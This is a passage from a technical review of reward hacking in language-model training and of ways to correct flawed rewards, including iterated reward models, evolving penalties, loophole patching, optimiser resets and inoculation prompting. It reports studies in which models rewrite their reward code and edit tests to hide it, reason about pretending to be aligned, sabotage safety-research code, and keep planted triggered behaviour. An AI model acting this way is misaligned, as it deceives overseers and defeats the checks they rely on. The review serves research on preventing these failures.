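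The first round produced the usual over-optimisation curve, with the judge's average score dropping sharply to below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the initial model passed about 200. In the fourth round, policies that started again from the initial model still had positive scores at that divergence. The gap between the proxy's scores and the judge's narrowed with each round, but for most methods the gains flattened after about three rounds.

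Some over-optimisation remained in every version. Two reward models can agree on average but disagree about the best answers, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the models' full score distributions, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. During each round, the two distributions became more alike and then moved apart at high KL. This makes sense because the policy first moves towards the kind of answers in the latest comparisons and then goes beyond them. The distributions moved apart fastest in the first round.

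Developers who retrain in rounds have to make three choices:

| Choice | Options tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which comparisons to keep | The latest round; all rounds pooled; a sample from all rounds, the size of one round | Pooling worked best |
| Which reward to maximise | The latest reward model; the average or the lowest score of all of them; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
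| Where the policy starts | The initial model; the previous round's policy; a blend of the two | Starting from the initial model was most robust |

The three ways of keeping data help to separate the benefit of newer comparisons from the benefit of having more of them. A reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so newer comparisons helped even when their number stayed the same. Pooling all 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round did better still, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. A sample of 1,000 pooled comparisons did only slightly better than the latest 1,000, so most of pooling's extra benefit came from having more data.

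The study did not include a single-round run with 4,000 comparisons of the initial model's answers, so it is unclear how much of the pooled result required retraining. The first reward model may also have been unusually easy to exploit, because it was trained on 1,000 comparisons, and reward models in Gao and colleagues' setup needed about 2,000 to do much better than chance. Developers who start with plenty of data may therefore gain less from further rounds.

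Combining reward models didn't work as well as pooling the data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores did no better than using the latest model alone. With 160 million parameters, using either the average or the lowest score worked much better and came close to pooling the data by the fourth round. Using several reward models also takes more compute, since each one must score every answer during training.

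### Restarting the policy

The initial model in these experiments had learned to imitate example answers before any reinforcement learning. Each round keeps what the previous policy learned, including its exploits, unless training restarts from this initial model.

Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered; their average score from the judge stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Policies that restarted, using the same method of sampling comparisons, improved every round. Policies that started partway between the previous round's starting and final weights also improved steadily on average, but this blended start did not fix the runs that had over-optimised most.

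Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to recover to falling entropy, meaning the policy's answers had become less varied. Reinforcement learning can make a good answer more common only if the policy sometimes produces it. Suppose a corrected reward model scores a good answer 1 and a hacked one 0. In the simplified policy that Shang and colleagues analysed, the good answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.09 when the policy gives that answer 10% of the time, but at only 0.001 when it gives it 0.1% of the time. Training takes about 76 times as long to raise the good answer's share to 50% from 0.1% as from 10%.

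Measuring the KL penalty from each round's starting policy can add to the problem, because resetting the reference policy this way preserves the errors of old reward models. But the penalty's weight was only 0.0001 in these experiments, so the loss of variety is the more likely explanation.

Restarting also limits each policy to the improvement possible in one round of training, and Wolf and colleagues suggest that blending might catch up with it over more rounds. Blending also worked better with the larger reward models, which are harder to exploit and so leave a better policy to start from. Restarting doesn't guarantee that the rounds will settle at a stable point either, since a small change in the reward model can still produce a very different policy.

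### Training a new policy on the finished reward

A restart also tests whether the latest reward model can train a policy without the earlier versions. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) ran this test on rewards learned by a method close to that of Christiano and colleagues. They trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the reward model and then trained a new policy on it from random weights. They generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could check how well each policy did by that reward.

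In the HalfCheetah task, a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. The experiment varied the first policy's total practice from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed, which changed how long the policy practised between rounds of comparisons. More practice improved the first policy but made the new policy worse.

They suggest the comparisons are responsible. With eight million steps, almost all the comparisons were between good runs, so the reward model learned little about the difference between flailing and beginning to run. A policy with random weights needs that information first. The original policy had already got past this stage under earlier versions of the reward, so it could do well even though the final version could not have trained it to run.

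Judging a changing reward by the policy that trained alongside it is risky, because that policy's success depends on the whole sequence of rewards and developers usually keep only the last one. If they use that last reward to train a larger model, the new model never trains on the earlier rewards. Pooling the comparisons helps only if enough of them cover early behaviour.

A second task shows how the missing data can lead to reward hacking. A simulated agent moves between two rooms and earns reward for staying in the inner one. Since the first policy soon stayed there, few comparisons covered the outer room, and some reward models mistakenly gave places in it high scores. Some new policies trained on a single reward model did much better than the original policy, but almost as many did much worse, with close to zero true reward.

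When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging reduces the chance of a large scoring error. If the models' errors on a given input are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the average's error is about 0.45. The original policy performed about the same with one reward model as with five, so testing only that policy would have missed the difference.

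It is unclear how far these results extend. More practice made no significant difference in the small environments with finitely many states, and McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies may not work at larger scale.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, had more success when they trained new policies on finished rewards. Instead of learning a reward from nothing, they started with a flawed hand-written one and learned a correction from comparisons:

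rₜ₊₁ = r_proxy + gₜ

The hand-written reward is r_proxy, and gₜ is a neural network that corrects it for each move. In each round, the researchers trained a policy on the corrected reward, compared its behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy, and refitted gₜ to all the comparisons collected so far.

The tasks were to control traffic, give insulin to a simulated patient, set pandemic restrictions and water tomatoes in a small grid. In the traffic task, the hand-written reward was the average speed of vehicles. Self-driving cars could raise it by blocking an on-ramp so that slower traffic never joined the highway.

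Suppose this reward scores a run with a blocked ramp at 5 and a normal run at 3, but people prefer the normal run. The correction could lower the blocked-ramp run's score below 3 or raise the normal run's score above 5. The training loss favours lowering the blocked-ramp run's score, because reward hacking often exploits scores that are too high. Raising the normal run's score would also reward any mistakes the reference policy made during that run. Where the hand-written reward already ranks two runs correctly, the loss keeps the correction small. Both of these biases in the loss weaken over the rounds, in case the original reward has other kinds of errors.

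Over three random seeds, this method matched or outperformed the alternatives in all four tasks once it had used its full budget of comparisons. Under several of the other methods, the true reward fluctuated or declined as comparisons accumulated, because small revisions to the reward changed the policy a lot. Without access to the true reward, developers would not know when to stop those methods.

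Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that new policies could be trained reliably on the finished rewards. Training them for longer gave the same or better results in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but performance eventually declined in the insulin task. The finished insulin reward was therefore good enough to train a new policy, but not to optimise without limit.

The hand-written starting point may explain the contrast with HalfCheetah, because it gives some guidance even in situations that the comparisons don't cover. The reference policy also supplies behaviour for comparison in every round, so the data do not come only from the policy being trained.

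The method also has a limited guarantee that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. If the reference were better, people would have preferred at least one of its runs to one of the policy's. The corrected reward would have to rank those runs the same way, so the policy could not be optimal for it. The proof assumes perfectly consistent preferences, a corrected reward that fits every comparison, and a policy that is exactly optimal for that reward. It does not bound how far either policy falls short of the best one.

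### Adding and retiring penalties

Retraining a reward model takes time, and the policy may exploit it in the meantime. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore left the reward model alone and added penalties while training continued. Their method, Dynalize, works as follows:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, receives 32 of the policy's recent responses, two to each of 16 prompts. It also receives their reward-model scores and the list of active penalties.
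2. GLM 5.2 searches the responses that scored above their group's average for flaws that the reward model seems to favour. It describes each flaw so that a judge could recognise it in a single response, and it must find examples under at least two prompts.
3. A second check discards proposals that overlap with active penalties. At most one new penalty is added each time.
4. A smaller and faster language model checks every training response against all the active penalties.
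5. If none of the responses at some step triggers a penalty, the penalty is retired.

The reward for a response y to a prompt x at step t is

rₜ(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y)

where r_RM is the reward model's score, the sum covers the penalties active at that step, and hⱼ is 1 if the response triggers penalty j and 0 otherwise. The weight λ was 0.5. A response that scores 1.2 but triggers two penalties therefore earns 0.2, less than a response that scores 0.9 and triggers none.

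The experiments trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the first, the model wrote a counsellor's replies to patients, and the reward model had learned from psychologists' preferences. These policies were tested on MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. In the second, the model wrote short stories and was tested on a creative-writing benchmark with scores from 0 to 100. The policy did not train on either benchmark's scores.

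| | Counselling: reward model only | Counselling: with penalties | Writing: reward model only | Writing: with penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best benchmark score | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Final benchmark score | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward-model score late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

The penalties reduced the decline from the best score to the final one by about 60% in both tasks. The final scores with penalties were higher than the best scores without them, so stopping early without penalties would have done worse than training to the end with them. In the tests of Rubric Dropout, by contrast, stopping early would have gained more than the method did.

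The benchmarks were independent of the reward but not entirely independent of the penalties, because GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and rated the results. When Baldo and colleagues had two other language models rate the same counselling conversations, the advantage late in training was at least as large (0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 from GLM 5.2's ratings). They don't report this check for the stories.

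About half of the late advantage in counselling came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which rates whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. Many of the penalties target these faults. The score for clinical accuracy rose much less, by 0.19 points. For each task, Baldo and colleagues report only one run with penalties and one without, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

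### How exploits spread and how penalties stop them

Training on the reward model alone spread a few patterns to most responses. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Nearly all the stories eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Patterns also spread to the model's reasoning, although the reward model never scored it. At first, 1% of reasoning traces included the name of the online forum that the story prompts came from, and this rose to 59%.

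With penalties, "Okay" spread in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it. The method can counter an exploit only after it has appeared in several responses.

Adding a penalty late may also make it less effective. Like GRPO, the training subtracts the average score of the 16 responses to each prompt, so a penalty that applies to all 16 cancels out. If a habit appears in 60% of responses, and the responses are independent, all 16 share it for only about 0.03% of prompts. At 99%, they share it for 85% of prompts, and the penalty has no effect on those. Penalties therefore work best while the policy still produces some responses without the habit. Over-optimised policies were hard to recover because of the same lack of variety.

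Over the 200 steps, 20 of GLM 5.2's proposals joined the counselling list. They included stacking several questions in one reply, adding unrequested explanations of psychology and telling patients what they had realised before they said so. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps and their penalties were retired. The most common ones became less frequent but persisted, so the list grew. At the end of training, replies from the policy without penalties averaged more than four of the listed faults, compared with fewer than two for the policy with penalties.

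Retiring a penalty can let the fault it targeted return. In the writing task, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25, later retired, and added again at step 45. Keeping every penalty would avoid this, but the judge would have to check a longer list, and an old penalty might start to penalize good responses.

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether longer conversations, without penalties, would expose repetitive habits to the reward model. They let the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies. With the reward model alone, the benchmark score still rose and then fell, and several of the same habits appeared.

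### Retraining on the discovered exploits

Baldo and colleagues used the list of penalties to test a more permanent correction. They built about 15,000 new pairs of counselling replies to the same prompts. In each pair, the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty, while the preferred reply triggered none and scored above the 75th percentile under the original reward model. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 examples, trained a new reward model and used it to train a policy.

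The policy also hacked the new reward model. The policy's benchmark score rose and then fell, while its reward-model score kept rising. When run with the new reward model, Dynalize produced mostly different penalties from the first set.

Accuracy on held-out comparisons gave no warning of this, since it was 78.5% for the old reward model and 78.6% for the new one.

Wolf and colleagues had better results from retraining, but it had several advantages in their experiment. They retrained over four rounds, and in each round the judge that defined success also labelled the new answers. Baldo and colleagues retrained once, with pairs based on a list of known faults instead of new judgements by psychologists. Because the preferred replies had to score well under the old reward model, the new pairs could also preserve errors that nobody had listed. The two results are compatible, since over-optimisation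 also remained after four rounds in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

### A new rule for every exploit

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied what happens when developers close every loophole as soon as a policy finds it. They built SocioHack, which contains 72 simulated situations, each with rules and a score. Of these, 32 are based on real regulations with known loopholes. In one situation, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on an air fare and 50 points for arriving. The policy can propose hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover.

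The policy reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan. A second language model simulates the consequences and calculates the score. After each training iteration, a language model writes a new rule, or patch, to close each loophole that a successful plan exploited. The patches stay in the policy's prompt permanently, and a plan that violates any of them earns zero reward. A valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far. It also earns up to 1 more depending on its rank among the valid plans.

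Over ten iterations of six plans each, the policy found on average 61% of the loopholes that had led to real reforms, though it had not been told to look for loopholes. When Liu and colleagues gave the same model the growing list of patches but did not train it, it found 43%. The patches alone therefore prompted some of the search for new exploits, and training made that search more effective.

They then extended training to 100 iterations in five of the situations based on real regulations:

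| Situation | Loopholes found | Patches added | Iteration with the best score | Plans that passed in the last iteration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 17% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 0% |
| Government procurement | 46 | 42 | 50 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 0% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 0% |

New loopholes kept appearing until the end, although most of the highest scores came early. At six plans per iteration, the airline policy produced about one new loophole for every nine plans. Later plans often used the same mechanism as earlier ones but worded it to fit the patches.

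Liu and colleagues attribute this to many patches blocking the visible form of an exploit but leaving its cause in place. For example, a rule against skipping the last flight of a one-way trip would still let a traveller buy a cheap return ticket and skip the flight home. Both plans work because the airline charges less for more flights, so closing the loophole fully would require changing how it sets prices.

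Multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20 delayed the first exploit but barely changed how many known loopholes the policy found. In three high-stakes situations, making the policy's plans less random reduced the share of known loopholes it found from 70% to 57% at best, and did so by limiting exploration in general.

Restarting the policy also had little effect, changing the share of known loopholes found in the three situations from 70% to 67%. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and resetting these every three iterations returned the policy to its original state. Restarting helped Wolf and colleagues because it removed undesirable learned behavior before training continued with a better reward. Here the original model could already find many loopholes, and the count included every loophole found during the run, even if the final policy no longer used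 it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Correction | Measure of quality outside the reward | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolf and colleagues | A new reward model each round | The simulated judge's score | Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | A learned correction to a hand-written reward | The true reward, known in simulation | Performance improved, but longer training harmed one task |
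| Baldo and colleagues | Penalties subtracted from a reward model's score | Benchmarks that language models rated | Scores were higher and declined less |
| Liu and colleagues | Permanent rules in the prompt, with zero reward for violations | None | New loopholes kept appearing |

Dynalize and SocioHack corrected different kinds of reward. In Dynalize, a counselling reply that avoids the penalties still gets a higher reward if psychologists would probably prefer it, so the policy can improve in a useful way once an exploit no longer raises the reward. SocioHack's score does not account for the regulation's purpose, so when a patch blocks one loophole, the policy still scores highest by finding another.

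SocioHack also puts its patches in the prompt, where the policy can adapt to their wording. Dynalize applies its penalties only to the reward, so the policy has to learn about them from its scores. This difference may help explain why SocioHack's exploits came to sound more compliant, but neither study tested this explanation by moving the corrections into or out of the prompt.

The measures of success differ even more. The number of loopholes found can only rise, so it cannot show whether the policy is improving. Dynalize would also look unsuccessful by that measure, since it added six of its 20 counselling penalties after step 150. Its benchmark scores show quality can hold up fairly well while new exploits keep appearing. The early peaks in SocioHack suggest that patches there may also have reduced what the policy gained from exploits, though they didn't end exploitation.

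In four of SocioHack's five long runs, none of the plans in the last iteration passed. The patches may have blocked only exploits, or they may have become so restrictive that they blocked legitimate plans as well. SocioHack has no independent measure that could show which happened, and six plans per iteration are too few to estimate the pass rate precisely. Rating how well each plan served the regulation's purpose would show whether the policy had run out of exploits or could no longer do anything useful.

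None of these experiments shows that changing the reward during training itself helps. In the most successful version of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, each policy started afresh and trained on one fixed reward model, so the objective changed only between policies. The version in which one policy continued through all the changes did worst. Baldo and colleagues did change the reward during a policy's training, but they did not compare this with a run that had all 20 penalties from the first step, so it is unclear whether the gains came from the timing of the penalties or simply from having them.

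## What earlier objectives leave behind in a model

Training is path-dependent if two runs that end on the same objective can produce different models because their earlier objectives differed. Whether Baldo and colleagues' 20 counselling penalties would have worked as well if applied from the first step depends on whether training was path-dependent in this way.

Training on a strongly convex loss removes the effect of earlier objectives, because gradient steps bring any two runs closer together wherever they start. With the loss (x − 3)² and a step size of 0.1, two runs that start 10 apart are about 0.0001 apart after 50 steps. The formula for the optimal policy in RLHF contains only the current reward, β and the reference policy, so in theory old rewards matter only if the reference policy was reset to one trained on them.

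A loss with two valleys behaves differently. Suppose the final loss is

f(x) = ¼(x² − 1)² − 0.1x

The loss f has a deep valley at x = 1.05 and a shallower one at x = −0.95, with a hilltop between them at about −0.101. Starting from x = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent on f reaches the deep valley. Now suppose the developers first train on ½(x + 1)², whose minimum is at −1. If they switch to f after one step, x has moved to −0.1 and still ends at 1.05. If they switch after two steps, x has moved to −0.19 and settles at −0.95, however long they train on f. Gradient noise can carry x over the hill, but this becomes less likely late in a run, when the steps are small.

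An earlier objective can also affect a neural network's later training through the optimiser's stored averages, a reduced ability to learn, and behaviours that the new objective never corrects.

### The optimiser's running averages

Most developers train language models with Adam or a close variant of it. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. With the standard settings, a new gradient g updates them as follows:

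a ← 0.9a + 0.1g

s ← 0.999s + 0.001g²

The parameter then moves by −γa/√s. Dividing by √s makes the step about γ long whatever the scale of the gradient. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.)

Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for a long time, and then a new objective changes it to −1, 0.1 or 10. The table shows each step as a multiple of γ. A minus sign means the parameter still moves the wrong way.

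| Steps since the switch | New gradient −1 | New gradient 0.1 | New gradient 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.80 | 0.91 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 4.87 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.25 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

When the gradient reverses, the first six steps go the wrong way, and the parameter takes 14 steps to get back to where it was when the objective changed. When the gradient shrinks, the old squared gradients keep the steps short for thousands of steps. When the gradient grows, the steps become up to five times too long, which can damage what the model has already learned.

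Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, tested the simplest remedy, which is to clear Adam's averages each time the objective changes. They tested it on Rainbow, a program that learns to play Atari games using targets calculated by a frozen copy of its own network. The objective changes whenever Rainbow replaces that copy, and clearing the averages at every replacement improved Rainbow's scores considerably.

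In *Adam on Local Time*, Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) kept the averages but reset the step counter that Adam uses for its starting correction. The correction then shortens the first steps after each change. In the example where the gradient grows to 10, this would keep every step below γ. Their version also did better than standard Adam on Atari games. For language models, *Scaling Up RL* reports clearing the optimiser's averages whenever it replaces the reference policy, so the results do not separate the effects of the two changes.

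Stale averages are the easiest problem to fix when developers correct an objective late in a run, and they often fade on their own. Many developers of language models use a decay rate of 0.95 instead of 0.999, so updates for the smaller gradient recover to half their normal size after about 70 steps instead of 3,500. Real gradients are also noisy. If noise makes up most of the squared gradient and is similar under the new objective, s hardly changes at the switch. Clearing the averages matters most when the gradients change scale and only a few hundred steps remain. The new averages are unreliable at first, so developers usually begin again with small updates.

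### Losing the ability to learn

Long training on changing targets can also make a network slower to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained an image classifier on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of object. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model. The later tasks were no harder, so the decline came from the state of the network.

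Training on earlier objectives can leave a network less able to learn new ones. One cause is units that output zero for every input. They receive no gradient, so training can't make them active again. Growing weights can also make a network harder to change. Dohare and colleagues kept their network able to learn by continually replacing a small share of its least useful units with new random ones.

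Early training can also do lasting harm in reinforcement learning. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues trained a simulated robot's network very heavily on its first few experiences, and the network never recovered. A new network learned well from the data that the damaged one had collected, so the data weren't the problem. Periodically resetting the network's last layers while keeping the stored experience improved learning on several benchmarks.

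Language models usually face far fewer changes of objective, but long training can make them harder to adapt too. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters. After the same instruction training, a version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks than one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to parameters becoming more sensitive to any change, so that fine-tuning damages more of what the model had learned. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that models gain more from fine-tuning if they were pre-trained with stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Some of these models performed better after fine-tuning than models with weaker decay, even though they had performed worse before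 it.

Both studies changed the objective only once, after a long period with a fixed one, so they are weak evidence that repeated reward revisions make a language model less able to learn. A policy that has stopped producing varied answers also responds slowly to a corrected reward, as Wolf and colleagues found, even if its weights can still learn.

Developers can test for lost plasticity by training an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, on the corrected reward. If the checkpoint improves much faster than the current model, training the current model further is a poor use of compute. If the current model produces good answers often enough but fails to learn from them, lack of variety is unlikely to be the cause.

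### Reward hacking that spreads and persists

A model can also keep a habit after the reward for it is removed. RLHF directly trains only the model's responses to the training prompts. If the corrected reward is applied only to chat prompts, a habit learned on coding tasks changes only to the extent that chat and coding behavior depend on the same weights. Training also leaves a habit in place if the new reward scores responses the same with or without it.

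In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied how far such habits spread by training a language model on a series of tasks whose rewards were deliberately easy to exploit. In the early tasks, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics or praising a poor poem. In later ones, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The model never trained on the final test, which gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward.

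After the full series, the model rewrote its reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials (0.14%). In seven of these, it also changed the code's tests so they would not reveal the edit. A model trained only to be helpful did neither in 100,000 trials. The series was built to lead from one exploit to the next, so these results don't show how often ordinary training would produce this behaviour.

Denison and colleagues then corrected the early objectives by training the model not to exploit the first tasks. The model tampered with its reward less often, but didn't stop. Mixing in ordinary harmlessness training throughout the series didn't prevent the tampering either.

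In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study with a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with an exit code that signals success. They put this information either in the model's prompt or in additional training documents. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding environments that Anthropic had used and knew to be exploitable.

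As the model learned to cheat on programming exercises, it also began to misbehave on unrelated tests. This spread from a narrow fault to broader harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, the model reasoned about pretending to be aligned. In 12% of trials on a codebase for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

Later RLHF on ordinary chat prompts removed the misbehaviour from chat-like tests but left it in agentic tasks, where the model works through a series of actions. Using more varied prompts in the safety training worked against it effectively. Both results fit the idea that a correction works mainly in the situations it covers.

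In other models, cheating has spread less to other kinds of misbehavior. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most runs learned to cheat, but broad misalignment was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed a colleague in 65% of trials on one test, but showed misalignment in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on three of the other five. In two of the four models, the training documents about cheating raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so the reward may not explain all of the effect. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that reward-hacking versions of o3-mini and GPT-4o scored 0% for misalignment on its main test, although an internal feature linked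 to toxic personas became more active in GPT-4o.

Cheating can also return after it seems to have stopped. In several of Golechha and colleagues' longer runs, the reward collapsed to near zero, and then the model learned to cheat again, more robustly. They have no explanation for this. A drop in cheating therefore does not establish that a correction has worked, especially if the reward fell at the same time.

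### What later safety training can hide

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later training on good examples removes emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on programs with security flaws and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless chat responses. The models could then pass the standard tests but still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the earlier training, for example by asking for the answer as Python code.

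Mixing the good and bad examples hid the problem in the same way. When flawed programs made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions that came with the code format. Without that format, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when flawed programs made up 90% of the data. Average results on ordinary questions can look good while the old behaviour remains, as they can when behaviour depends on which objective the input reveals. These models learned from examples instead of rewards, but Anthropic's RLHF result follows the same pattern.

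Hubinger and colleagues had earlier tested models in which they had planted harmful behaviour that was set off by a trigger. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, this behaviour could survive supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts. In some cases, training on adversarial prompts made the model recognise its trigger more precisely, so the behaviour was harder to find. Planted behaviour may be more durable than behaviour that a flawed reward produces by accident.

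Developers who correct a reward late in a run should therefore test the model with the same formats, tools and kinds of task that the old reward applied to. If the old behaviour appears, they can train on those settings directly. Returning to a checkpoint from before the behaviour developed is more reliable, but discards all the training since then.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can leave a flawed reward in place and change the instructions the model is trained with. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that producing it counts as following instructions. Developers remove the request when the model is in use, and the model should then be less likely to misbehave without being asked.

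In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions that gave the right output only for the one test case shown. The model learned to write such solutions when the training prompts were ordinary. It later cheated less and solved more problems correctly if the training prompts had explicitly asked for these solutions. With two of the four prompts that did so, it solved more problems than before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Unrelated instructions, such as a request for lower-case letters, worked much worse, so the benefit did not come only from using different prompts in training and testing.

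Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were always in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general.

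In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the logit of the response being trained is 1 minus its current probability. Suppose a model would give a certain cheating answer 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt. The push is then 0.99. If adding a request to cheat to the prompt raises the probability to 60%, the push is only 0.40, and part of it strengthens the link between the request and the answer.

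The evidence only partly supports this explanation. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues examined, prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth case, a Qwen model that learned to cheat, none of the prompts produced cheating before training, yet they still suppressed it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that such prompts often fail to draw out the unwanted trait, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests.

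Both 2025 papers on inoculation prompting tested only supervised fine-tuning. The main evidence from reinforcement learning is Anthropic's study, in which a one-line change to the prompt reduced the final misalignment in other behaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in over 99% of cases during training. Golechha and colleagues could not clearly reproduce the benefit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six different prompts, and it learned to cheat with all of them. On two tests, misalignment was highest with inoculation prompts. They used only one model, and their KL penalty may have limited misalignment in every run, so their results cast doubt on the benefit but don't refute it.

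To use the method, developers have to know about the unwanted behaviour before training, and small changes in wording can alter its effect. Asking a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced flattery much more than asking it to "respond as if" it was. Wichers and colleagues also found early signs that the protection weakens over longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request.

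The most serious objection to inoculation is that it may only make the behaviour depend on a trigger. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen models on harmful advice with a prompt that described the model as a malicious assistant. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt (the instruction that normally precedes a conversation) and 48.1% of the time with the malicious prompt.

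Harmless prompts can act as triggers too. Tan and colleagues found that telling a model to write secure code could bring out misalignment in a model inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Kwon and colleagues explain part of this by comparing the model's internal activity just before it answers. The more closely the activity for a prompt resembled that for the inoculated training examples, the more often the model gave misaligned answers. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller models, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. This correlation doesn't show that the similar activity causes the misaligned answers.

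Making the cue more unusual has not solved the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied the unwanted behaviour to a specially created token, but prompts without the token could still produce it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes requesting the unwanted trait only in examples that contain it, and giving clean examples neutral, unrelated or opposite prompts, so that fewer prompts act as triggers. Training on the model's own responses, as reinforcement learning normally does, may also help. Dubiński and colleagues found that it lowered the rate of triggered misalignment but did not eliminate it.

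Inoculation has to be in place while a model learns the behaviour, so it works poorly as a late correction. If developers discover a flaw in the reward halfway through a run, they could add the request for the behaviour to the remaining prompts, but the earlier steps have already rewarded the behaviour under ordinary prompts. To get the full benefit, they would have to go back to an earlier checkpoint and repeat the training with the new prompts.

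### A useful inheritance

Earlier training can also protect a model from a later flawed reward. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on clean mathematics data with supervised learning and recorded the main directions in which its weights moved. During later reinforcement learning on prompts that contained a loophole, they kept only the part of each gradient along those directions.

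Ordinary training reached a proxy reward of nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps by exploiting the loophole. Its true reward, measured without the loophole, peaked at 0.505 and fell to zero by the end of the second pass through the data. With five directions from the clean training, the true reward was still 0.529 at that point. With only one direction, the model did not reach the same level of exploitation within 400 steps.

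The study is preliminary and tested one model on one kind of loophole. The method needs clean examples from the start, and its restriction could keep the model from learning a skill that a later objective requires but the clean data did not teach. Deng and colleagues report early success with updating the trusted directions during training, which would loosen the restriction but could also admit directions that a flawed reward reinforces.

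## When people's preferences change during training

In the cases so far, the proxy changed while the intended objective stayed fixed. The intended objective can also change, because people's preferences change. Developers may not be able to tell from the feedback alone whether the proxy or the intended objective has changed.

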